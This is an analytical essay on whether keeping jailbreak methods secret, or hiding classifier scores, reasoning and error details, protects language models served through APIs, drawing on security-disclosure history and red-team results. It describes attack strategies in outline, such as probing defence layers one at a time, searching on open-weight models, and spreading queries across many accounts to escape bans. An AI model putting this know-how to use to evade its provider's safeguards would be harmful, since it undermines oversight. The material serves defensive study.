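# Secrecy and Publication of Attack Methods as a Defence for Language Models Behind Public APIs

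## Secrecy, disclosure and models reached through an API

A large language model is an AI system that takes in text and writes text in reply. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their most capable models on their own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sends text over the internet and the provider sends back the model's reply, so the customer never holds a copy of the model. Providers add safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. They worry most about help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and with attacks on computer systems.

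A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anyone with an account can look for one, and whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell. Publishing the method gives it to people who would misuse it. Keeping it secret may leave other providers vulnerable to it, and keeps researchers from studying it. Computer-security specialists have argued about this choice for decades. They call reliance on an attacker's ignorance "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism. Whether that criticism applies to a model behind an API depends on how its safeguards work and what is kept secret.

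### The path of one request

When a customer's program sends a question, it includes a credential that identifies the account, so the provider can connect the question with everything else that account has asked.

Text sent to a well-guarded model first passes through a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used two. One checks the incoming request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. The team trained both on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of harmful and permissible content.

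If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it, because its provider has trained it to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Even by OpenAI's own figures, roughly one request in twelve got past refusal training alone, which is a good reason to have other layers.

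Two classifiers that each read half of a conversation can miss a harmful answer that looks innocent without its question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fixed much of this problem with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. Running a large classifier over all traffic takes a lot of compute, so the system first checks each exchange with a linear probe, a formula that needs very little compute because it reuses numbers the model already computes. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the probe multiplies the model's internal activations ψ by learned weights W, adds a constant b and converts the result into a probability of harm, σ(W·ψ + b). Most exchanges pass this check. The rest go to a second stage, where the probe and a separate classifier decide together. When the team ran the system alongside real traffic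 without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% that the 2025 system had refused.

The last layer works after the model has answered. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to find jailbreaks that the live ones missed, and pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. OpenAI also has offline detection, and applies stricter refusals to accounts it rates as higher risk.

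An ordinary API user sees little of this machinery. According to Anthropic's customer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a normal response rather than an error, with a refusal marker and usually the policy area that set off the classifier, such as "cyber" or "bio". The block can come before any text or in the middle of an answer. The marker is the same when the model itself declines, but Anthropic tells customers that the category label shows which classifier fired. The user does not see a score, a threshold or the classifier's parameters. Customers can have the API automatically pass a declined request to another model and can see which model answered, but Anthropic does not publish its default routing for each model.

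A program can reword a request and resend it until it hits the account's rate limits, and every refusal or answer reveals a little about which requests the system blocks. Anthropic bills for refusals in three of its five categories, including biology, even when the model has produced no text. Anthropic says this is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts at circumvention. It charges only in categories where it measures few false alarms. Cyber is not one of them, so neither a legitimate security researcher nor an attacker pays for a request that triggers that classifier before any output.

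Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. Cunningham and colleagues use the 2025 paper's definition of a universal jailbreak, which is one that consistently gets past the safeguards on most target questions in one domain. They gave testers eight questions about weapons and compared each answer with what an unguarded model would have written. A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one behaviour. Anthropic concedes that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to non-universal jailbreaks, which extract some information in particular circumstances. Breadth matters because serious harm tends to take several steps, and Anthropic points out in its proposal for rating jailbreaks that a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them.

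### Three different secrets

Secrecy can mean hiding the attack method, the design of the defence or the model's internals. People often conflate these, but the arguments for and against secrecy differ for each.

The attack method is the jailbreak, meaning the knowledge that a certain way of asking works. The finder has this knowledge, and so does the provider if the finder has reported it. Other people have access to the same model, so neither the finder nor the provider can stop them from discovering the same jailbreak.

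The design of the defence includes which classifiers are used and where, their training data, what counts as harmful, and the threshold of suspicion at which the system blocks an exchange. Providers already publish much of this. Cunningham and colleagues published their architecture. Anthropic has detailed which cybersecurity tasks the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 should block and which they should allow, and it publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The thresholds and the trained classifiers remain private.

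The model's internals are its parameters and the activations they produce. A developer who releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, permanently gives up the secrecy of these internals. The external safeguards also become optional, because people who run the model themselves don't have to run the classifiers. An attacker can then experiment indefinitely without anyone watching. With an API, the experiments run on the provider's machines, where they leave records.

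A provider can choose which details to publish and which to keep secret. Cunningham and colleagues published the design of their defence and two general classes of attack on its predecessor, but the parameters of the model and classifiers stayed private.

### Looking for the key

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces distrust of obscurity to 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. The telegraph had multiplied the messages that armies needed to protect, and codebooks were easy to capture. Kerckhoffs's second rule was that the system must not require secrecy, and that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Only the key, a short secret that the correspondents could change at will, had to stay hidden. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the rule as the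 assumption that the enemy knows the system.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder of MIT applied the idea to computers in a 1975 tutorial, calling it "open design". *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces the tutorial's pages for a university course. They wrote that protection mechanisms "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" but on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect. They argued that reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it, that sceptical users can check that it is good enough for their purposes, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

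In a footnote to the same tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder report a dissent that bears on hosted models more than the main text does. People from military security generally accepted that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but some would keep the design secret anyway, because secrecy makes breaking in harder and especially raises the risk of detection. A classifier on a provider's own servers is not widely distributed, so Saltzer and Schroeder's third reason loses much of its force, though the other two still hold. An attacker who has to probe a hidden classifier must also send queries that the provider can log.

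A key is an acceptable secret and a design is not, partly because a key is short enough to guard. A key is also random. A 128-bit key is one of 2^128 equally likely values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need some 10^19 years to try them all. With a sound cipher, a wrong guess gives no hint that it was close. A key is also easy to replace. If it leaks, its owners can choose another without changing the rest of the system.

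A deployed model does have one real key, the credential that identifies the account. It keeps out people without an account but does nothing to stop an attacker who has signed up for one. It is more useful when the provider chooses its customers. Anthropic vets some organisations by hand and lets them use models without the usual classifier restrictions, and OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to selected groups. These schemes still work when everyone knows how they operate, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

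The classifiers are harder to categorise. The probe's W and b are a modest list of numbers that the provider can retrain with little compute, but an attack on the old probe would have a fair chance against the new one. The numbers are learned from training data rather than chosen at random, so a new probe trained on the same data would probably have its boundary in much the same place. Attackers can also learn from wrong guesses, since the system answers some phrasings and refuses others.

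Classifiers are far weaker than cryptographic keys. In Cunningham and colleagues' experiments, paid testers sent about 695,000 queries to the two-classifier system and found 13 high-risk jailbreaks, meaning they answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. That is roughly one per 53,000 queries. Testers found two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, or one per 113,000. A cryptographic key that fell after that many guesses would be 17 or 18 bits long. The comparison is loose, since skilled testers do not guess at random and two successes are little evidence for a rate. No tester found a universal jailbreak against the final system in more than 1,700 hours. Still, no one can calculate in advance how long a classifier will resist attack, as they can for a key.

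An attack method is almost the opposite of a key, because the provider did not choose it, often does not know it exists and cannot replace it. Once the method is public, the provider's only remedy is to change the defence.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles helps to explain why unknown jailbreaks are so common. They advised designers to refuse access by default and list what is allowed. If such a system has a mistake in it, someone is wrongly refused and complains, whereas a system that lists what to block tends to fail by letting things through, which nobody may notice. Models sold for general use mostly answer by default and block what looks harmful. Anthropic moved some way towards refusing by default with Fable 5, where a cyber request has to look clearly safe to avoid triggering the classifier. The company accepts that this "safety margin" blocks a good deal of harmless work.

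### What carries over from computer security

Hall and colleagues write about transparency in AI generally and set aside the security of AI systems as a separate subject, so their paper offers a careful but untested analogy. They grant that obscurity can work. If a designer builds in the best protection available and then also hides the design, attackers have to work out how the system functions before they can break it. But Hall and colleagues consider it risky to rely on obscurity as the main protection, and say it breeds false confidence. They argue that closed systems have tended to become less robust over decades because fewer outsiders examined them.

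They also locate the vulnerability in the flaw rather than in any particular attack, so hiding an attack leaves the flaw for someone else to find. This applies almost unchanged to language models. The next step in the argument, that publishing an attack helps get the flaw repaired, applies less well. A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code can often stop every attack that depended on it. A jailbreak exploits something much more diffuse, the way a model responds to an unlimited variety of text, and training against one phrasing may leave similar phrasings working. Anthropic suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect jailbreak resistance. If so, publishing an attack leads to less repair than it would in ordinary software.

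Of the differences Hall and colleagues list, the one about metrics matters most here. AI systems rely on numerical stand-ins for what people want, and by Goodhart's law a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Full disclosure of a system can therefore make it worse at its job, and they know of no good analogue to this in security research. A harm classifier is such a metric, and if its exact scoring is published, people will tailor what they write to the score. This is a reason to hide part of the defence's design, but not to hide attacks.

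Hall and colleagues see a second difficulty in deciding whom to tell. The owner of a faulty program is usually obvious. But if a model can leak passages from its training data, the finder might owe a report to the developer, the owner of the data or the people the data describe, and their interests may conflict. Jailbreaks are simpler because the provider is clearly one party, but if a method works on several companies' models, there are several companies to tell. Hall and colleagues also mention a suggestion by Sam Marks, who drew on Jeff Kaufman's comparison of biosecurity and computer security, that biosecurity may be the better analogy for AI, mainly because its vulnerabilities are similarly hard to fix.

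### Forms of disclosure

In security, non-disclosure means that the person who finds a flaw keeps it from the public, which suits those who want to use the flaw or sell it. A provider can also keep flaws secret by accepting reports only under a confidentiality agreement. Full disclosure means publishing the flaw and its details immediately. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the provider first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. The period between the report and publication is called the embargo.

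The debate over whether to publish security flaws is older than computers. In 1851 the locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs showed the public how to pick the best locks of the day, and told his critics that criminals already knew far more than he could teach them. The institutions that handle disclosure of software flaws date from 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-replicating program, crippled much of the early internet. The US government responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which collected reports of flaws and passed them to vendors. It withheld details while vendors worked on fixes, and some vendors were slow. Impatient researchers turned to Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, and posted their findings there in full.

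Vendors hated full disclosure. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called it "information anarchy" and urged people who found flaws to withhold the details. The security writer Bruce Schneier defended it in a 2007 essay as "a damned good idea". He wrote that companies had ignored private reports and sometimes threatened the people who sent them, and that they began to patch reliably only when publication embarrassed them. Researchers have since tried to measure how much disclosure speeds up patching. Supporters of full disclosure add that several people often find the same flaw independently, so an embargo may leave victims unaware of a flaw that some attackers already know about.

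Most of the field has settled on a compromise in which the finder of a flaw gives the vendor time to fix it before publishing. Google helped to establish the fixed deadline, commonly 90 days but as little as seven if attackers are already using the flaw, after which the finder publishes whether or not the vendor has finished. According to Hall and colleagues, security researchers widely believe that disclosure should happen in stages and end in some form of publication. Hall and colleagues also note that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the testing that produces reports, although AI companies have begun to open their own reporting programmes.

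Disclosure has different consequences for hosted models than for installed software. After a software vendor issues a patch, customers sometimes take years to install it, and attackers use the published details against those who have not. An AI provider updates its own servers, so every user of the hosted model gets the new defence at once, which ought to allow short embargoes. But hosting also weakens one of the best arguments for full disclosure, that it lets people protect themselves. An administrator who learns of a software flaw can switch off the affected program, whereas someone who might be harmed by a criminal using a jailbroken model must rely on the provider to act. A coordinated embargo also needs a point at which the flaw counts as fixed, which is hard to identify when a provider has blocked the reported wording but cannot be sure it has blocked the underlying method.

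## How other people find an unpublished attack

An embargo on a jailbreak protects people only until someone else finds the method. Other users test ideas by hand, run automated searches, and try attacks that work on other models. People who have a working method sometimes share it.

### Routes to the same method

Searching by hand takes little equipment. A jailbreak is typically a few English sentences, according to The Indian Express. Many people start looking at once when a major model is released. Testers spent about 5,000 hours attacking OpenAI's GPT-5, yet at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it after its release in August 2025, SC Media reported. *The state of the art in AI model jailbreaks* (Wilson, 2026) reports that outsiders got past some of the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 about a week after their release in June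 2026. These people may not all have found the same method.

Other people can find an unpublished attack if it combines public techniques, because they start from much the same material. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper of the training programme MATS and Adam Gleave of the safety non-profit FAR.AI describe research by one of them that combined simple, publicly available techniques. It produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested. Ten public techniques would give 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, few enough for one patient person to try them all.

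The resources needed for an automated search depend heavily on the defence. According to The Indian Express, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 in 2025 to draw harmful answers from six models, and more than 80% of their attacks on Google and OpenAI models worked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a much larger search that OpenAI ran against its own full set of safeguards. It took over 700,000 hours of processor time, or about a month on 1,000 processors.

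OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from that search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it succeeded on none. Few outsiders could afford a search on that scale, but people working by hand found other ways past the safeguards.

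An attacker can also download an open-weight model, look for jailbreaks on it in private and send only the promising ones to the hosted model, so the provider's logs contain a handful of attempts rather than thousands. Researchers showed in 2023 that attacks computed on open-weight models could work on commercial chatbots. Searching in private removes much of the advantage claimed by the military dissenters in Saltzer and Schroeder's footnote, who thought secrecy made attackers easier to detect.

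Why attacks transfer between models is not well understood, though Angell (2026) and others are studying it. One likely reason is that the leading companies all build their safeguards with the same basic techniques. The Indian Express reported that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing requests as poetry. One of the researchers, Piercosma Bisconti, said that almost any change of style could work. But an attacker who searches on an open-weight model, without the provider's classifiers, learns how to beat refusal training and very little about the other layers of defence.

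The Indian Express reports that some people who find new jailbreaks keep them secret so that they can use them before companies close the loophole. Others may sell them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher may prefer the black market if there are no legitimate and well-paid ways to report a jailbreak. They also cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

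A provider cannot distinguish a hoarded method from an undiscovered one until somebody uses it. Each use of a jailbreak then leaves a record with the provider, whereas a software exploit runs on the victim's computer, where the vendor may never see it. If a hoarder uses a jailbreak often, the provider is therefore likely to discover and block it.

### How often people find the same software flaw

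Rediscovery matters to governments. An intelligence agency that finds a software flaw can keep it for spying or report it to the vendor, and keeping it is more dangerous if criminals are likely to find it too. Two American studies from 2017 tried to estimate that likelihood and got very different results.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND Corporation, 2017) examined a private research group's 14-year collection of 207 zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can use before the vendor knows of them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that outsiders found and publicised 5.7% of the flaws within a year, and under 1% within 90 days. Over the whole life of the collection, 40% became public, and the average exploit had a life expectancy of 6.9 years.

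In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched the bug records of four open-source projects for serious flaws that at least two parties had reported. They found 340 among 2,679 serious flaws, or 12.7%. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1% to 9%.

| Collection | Flaws | Found again within three months | Found again overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 1,798 | 9.5% | 10.8% |
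| Android | 352 | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 472 | — | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 57 | — | 3.5% |
| RAND's private collection | 207 | under 1% | 5.7% in a year |

Much of the gap comes from the choice of flaws. Ablon and Bogart wanted a sample like the arsenal of a sophisticated state, so theirs came from skilled people who wanted flaws they could use. Herr and colleagues took any serious flaws that people reported, and some of those were presumably easy to find. Their figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, suggest that people find a flaw again more often when it is more ordinary, with a rate of 16.9% for the most severe class and 28.1% for the next.

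The studies also recorded different events. Ablon and Bogart looked for flaws that had become public. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that this omits the discoveries critics fear most, those that criminals and foreign governments keep secret (The Intercept, 2017). Herr and colleagues counted reports to the vendor, a method that also omits these discoveries.

The studies also differ in how long they could observe a second find. Once a vendor has published a patch, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could observe few rediscoveries after that point. More than 60% of the rediscoveries they recorded in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Ablon and Bogart's annual rate, spread evenly, would give about 1.4% in 90 days, but they found less than that. The two studies' rates differ by a factor of two to four over a year, but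 by a factor of ten or twenty over three months. In their joint conference talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, Herr and Ablon (2017) warned that the choice of interval can change the rate significantly.

Neither number is very reliable. Herr and colleagues had to lower their Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points after publishing a first version. Some of the Chrome duplicates had come from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice. The study's records also miss real duplicates. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, after it had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL's page credits only one of them.

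The Harvard figures are probably the closer guide for a jailbreak that an outsider finds and reports. RAND's fit better when a skilled group develops a method and keeps it to itself. Even a well-guarded stockpile of attacks can leak without anyone rediscovering them. Herr and colleagues cite the theft of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, which made the WannaCry worm possible.

### The chance of a second finder

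OpenAI and Anthropic could count duplicate reports of jailbreaks in their own bug bounties, but outsiders can't, because confidentiality agreements cover the submissions. They would also need a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. This is harder than matching reports of a software flaw, which are duplicates if they lead to the same faulty code, because two prompts may use the same idea in almost entirely different words.

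Jailbreaks may be rediscovered at a higher rate than software flaws, because far more people can write a persuasive paragraph than can read browser code, and a method that works on several companies' models can be found on any of them. But there are enormously many possible texts, and an attack that has to beat several layers of defence at once may need an unusual combination of parts. The rate therefore probably depends heavily on the kind of method.

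Suppose that each try at finding a particular method succeeds with probability p, and that the tries do not affect one another. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, and n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people make ten tries each, or 5,000 in total. If each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the method, the chance that someone finds it is about 99%. If each try has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the overall chance is only about 5%, but with another 5,000 tries every week it passes 50% in the fourteenth week and 90% within a year.

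The smaller value of p is close to testers' results. At the rates in Cunningham and colleagues' experiments, another 5,000 queries would have about a 9% chance of producing a high-risk jailbreak against the two-classifier system and a 4% chance against the exchange classifier. The chance of finding one particular method would be lower, because these figures cover any high-risk jailbreak.

Real tries are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. People copy each other. If the 5,000 tries are 100 ideas that 50 people each repeat, the effective number of tries is nearer 100, and at p = 1/1,000 the chance of finding the attack falls from 99% to about 10%. But attackers also learn from refusals, so their later tries are better than their first. Providers also restrict or ban accounts that keep probing.

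People who use the same tools or follow the same news also tend to find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues count it as a genuine rediscovery when two parties find a bug with the same open-source tool, since attackers can run that tool too. They also describe how two well-known researchers spent months finding flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner, after which anyone watching could guess that it was a good place to look. A provider that announces a fix for an unnamed jailbreak may give a similar hint, depending on how much it says about the area affected.

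Nobody knows p, the chance that a single try finds a newly reported jailbreak, but the report is evidence about it. Suppose half of all jailbreaks are easy, with p = 1/1,000, and half are hard, with p = 1/100,000. A search of 5,000 tries would find an easy one 99% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. If such a search finds a jailbreak, the odds are about 20 to 1 that it is an easy one, and a second search of the same size has roughly a 95% chance of finding it again. The same search would have only a 52% chance of finding a jailbreak picked at random from the whole set. So when a casual user reports a jailbreak, the provider should assume that others will find it soon, if they have not already. The provider cannot infer this from a report by specialists with unusual access, because few other people search the way they do.

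An attacker can use any jailbreak that works, not only the one under embargo. If a model has 200 universal jailbreaks and each has a 1/100,000 chance of turning up on a given try, then about one try in 500 will turn up one of them, and an attacker who makes 5,000 tries will almost certainly find one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's count suggests that some models are in this position. Keeping one method secret might do very little to protect them.

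### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports on AISI's review of two years of testing. Every system AISI had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, but universal jailbreaks were taking longer to find.

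In a more recent test, AISI's experts needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak drew prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks that the model carries out step by step. A configuration problem then kept AISI from confirming that OpenAI's fix worked.

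OpenAI tightened the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, until they blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks worked in long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported by launch, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

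OpenAI replies that AISI's testers had advantages that a real attacker would lack. They could read the reasoning of the AI monitor that judges the model's answers, had the exact wording of the policy it enforces, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. These advantages probably matter a great deal, because someone who can see which layer blocked an attack, and why, can fix the attack one piece at a time, whereas an ordinary user sees little more than a refusal. But OpenAI gives no figure for how long the same people would have taken without the extra access, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

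The hours also don't include the testers' earlier experience. OpenAI says that many of its outside testers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. An expert's six hours may draw on years of earlier attacks, and a beginner would need much longer. But there are many beginners. If a beginner needed 600 hours, a hundred times as long as AISI took on GPT-5.5, twenty hobbyists who each spent ten hours a week and shared what they learned would put in that much work in three weeks.

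### Which methods can stay secret

Keeping an attack method secret gives almost no protection if many people would think of it anyway. The Indian Express reports that researchers at the security company LayerX got past Claude's safeguards simply by claiming to be doing legitimate work. Honest customers make similar claims all the time, so an embargo could hardly have hidden the method. Secrecy is not much more useful against changes of style or simple combinations of public techniques. The same is true of attacks that work on several companies' models, since people can find them on the model with the weakest defences and then try them on the others.

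An embargo is more likely to work for a long, intricate attack fitted to one provider's classifiers, particularly if the attack fails on open-weight models. An outsider then has to search on the hosted model, with little feedback and the provider watching. Some of the jailbreaks that AISI found in GPT-5.6 Sol may be of this kind, given how much the testers could see. The protection would probably last weeks or months rather than the years that Ablon and Bogart found for software exploits, but hosted models also change quickly. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in eleven months, so three months of secrecy could cover a good part of a model's time as its provider's newest.

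## What hiding the defence achieves

A provider can't stop outsiders from discovering an attack, but it can control much of what they learn about its defence. It can keep its classifiers private, return less information with each answer and give no reason for a refusal. These measures make the classifiers' mistakes slower to find but don't correct them. How much the delay helps depends on how many questions an attacker can ask.

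### What an attacker cannot see

An attacker with a copy of a classifier can read the exact score it gives each text, but one who can reach it only through an API usually learns just whether the system blocked the request. Suppose a system blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and a change of wording lowers a request's score from 0.95 to 0.90. The system blocks both versions, so the attacker can't tell that the change helped without seeing the scores.

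The attacker can make up for this by testing on a large number of requests. Suppose one version of a jailbreak gets 1% of harmful requests past the classifier and another gets 2%. Telling which is better takes about 2,300 requests with each version, by a standard statistical calculation that assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. A jailbreak may need hundreds of such improvements.

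UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* confirms that hiding scores hinders attackers, but that they can overcome it. Most earlier automated attacks fail when the attacker sees only whether a request was blocked, because they need scores or other detailed feedback. AISI built an automated search that doesn't need this feedback. It took about 660,000 queries and $330 to beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and $210 to beat the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. The resulting jailbreaks also worked on harmful questions that the search had not used. Against Anthropic's system, the answers earned an average of 25.5% of the available marks for technical detail, or 68% once the testers added basic prompting techniques.

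A provider can also withhold token probabilities. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one, and some APIs can return these numbers along with the text. An attacker could use them to see that a new wording had made the model slightly more likely to comply, even if it still refused. Without them, the attacker can still estimate the probabilities by asking repeatedly and counting how often the model complies, but this can take thousands of queries instead of one. If a model complies once in a thousand attempts, an attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. Noticing that a new wording has doubled that rate takes more than 20,000 attempts with each wording.

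Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may reveal which rule the model is applying or what made a request look suspicious, which would help an attacker revise the request. An attacker who cannot see the reasoning can only compare the requests the model answers with those it refuses.

Providers have become more secretive about this reasoning. In May 2025 Anthropic still showed about 95% of Claude 4's thought processes in full, according to a company document quoted on the weblog of Willison (2026), a software developer. The leading companies now return a summary or an encrypted block instead, partly to protect against jailbreaks and partly to stop competitors from training models on the reasoning. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) showed that people with ordinary API access could recover hidden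 reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. By October 2026, three earlier extraction methods recovered nothing from Claude Sonnet 5.5 when Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested them in *RECAST*. Wang and colleagues say they can reconstruct the reasoning without access to the hidden text, though a plausible reconstruction need not match what the model wrote.

Error messages can reveal which layer blocked a request. Suppose a request has to get past three layers, and an attacker has ten ideas for beating each one. If error messages showed which layer blocked each request, the attacker could work on one layer at a time and would need at most 30 attempts. If all refusals looked the same, the attacker might have to try up to 1,000 combinations. The real difference is probably smaller, since one idea may beat two layers, and an attacker can pick up other clues, such as an answer that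 breaks off halfway, which shows that the system let the request itself through.

Vague error messages also hinder honest customers. A developer whose program keeps getting refusals needs to know whether to reword the requests, switch models or apply for special access. In most cases, Anthropic gives its customers a label for the policy area, which gives up some of the protection that identical refusals would provide.

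### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers in the 2010s learned to distrust defences that only made attacks harder to compute. They were trying to stop adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Attackers usually make these images using the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. They adjust the pixels in the direction that increases the error, recalculate the gradient, and repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.

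By 2018 several teams had reported defences that stopped these attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine of them from that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Their developers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. Some added a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others added randomness, or processed the image in so many stages that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

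These defences made adversarial examples harder to find but left most of them in place. Athalye and colleagues restored a usable gradient by replacing the step that blocked it with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over many random runs. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

One of the broken defences resized and padded each image at random. Its designers reported that the classifier still got 32.8% of images right under their strongest attack, and they dismissed an attack covering more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found a way to carry out such an attack, and accuracy fell to zero. Another defence encoded the pixel values differently, and its designers reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that the same kind of training achieved without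 the encoding.

The second case had included a warning sign. Adversarial images made for a different classifier reduced accuracy to 67%, so they did more damage than the designers' direct attack on their own system. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the direct attack must have been weak. The designers had wrongly taken its poor results as evidence that their defence was strong.

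The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both trained the classifier on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the more modest claims made for these defences, whose accuracy under attack was 47% and 15%.

These designs were public, so their failure is only indirect evidence about secrecy. But a hidden threshold resembles an obfuscated gradient in that the classifier makes the same mistakes whether or not the attacker can see the scores. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

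Their remedy was to test every defence with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. When testers don't know how a defence works, their results depend partly on that ignorance, which real attackers may not share for long. An employee can leak the design, or an attacker can work it out. Evaluators of language models now commonly assume that the attacker knows the defence, and in 2025 researchers tested a range of published defences on that assumption.

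A provider can test its defence against a knowledgeable attacker and still hide a good deal. Athalye and colleagues say that a credible test should at least give the attacker the model's architecture, its training method and the ability to send queries. They accept that a defender might keep the parameters secret, and might return only the top label instead of detailed scores. They also note that one defence they broke may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know its exact details.

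### Making queries expensive

Athalye and colleagues also say that it makes no sense to assume an attacker will stop after a few thousand steps. They are right when the attacker has a copy of the classifier and can leave a computer running overnight. With a hosted model, the provider decides how many steps the attacker gets. This is the best argument for concealment, because hiding the scores forces an attacker to send more queries, which the provider can limit, record and punish.

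AISI's search used 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system, each costing about a twentieth of a cent, so the price would deter hardly anyone. Rate limits and account bans matter much more. At 1,000 queries a day, a single account would need almost two years to finish the search, and the provider would probably have changed the classifier long before then. AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and says that repeated flags would probably have got a normal account banned.

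An attacker could spread the search over many accounts. If the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the provider banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would use up 3,300 accounts, all sending similar requests. A classifier that judges each exchange separately would miss that pattern, so AISI recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

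Concealment and monitoring work much better together than separately. An extra 600,000 queries cost an attacker only about $300 if nobody reads the logs, while visible scores may let an attacker succeed with so few queries that there is little to notice in them. The skill required is also an obstacle. AISI spent months developing its method, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help.

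Open-weight models do not have this protection. Anyone running one can calculate gradients, read every token probability and study any classifier that comes with it. The developer cannot ban that person or force anyone to install an update, and can hide something only by leaving it out of the release.

Even behind an API, hiding scores does less to stop someone who finds a jailbreak through experience or luck, because that person may need few queries. It also does little against a method developed on another model. A provider that relies on concealment should therefore worry most about attacks that look like ordinary use from the start.

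### Anthropic's published design

Anthropic published most of the design of its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues described the architecture and training method and included the full constitutions, but left out some details "to preserve system security". They also explained the architecture to the people they paid to attack the classifiers.

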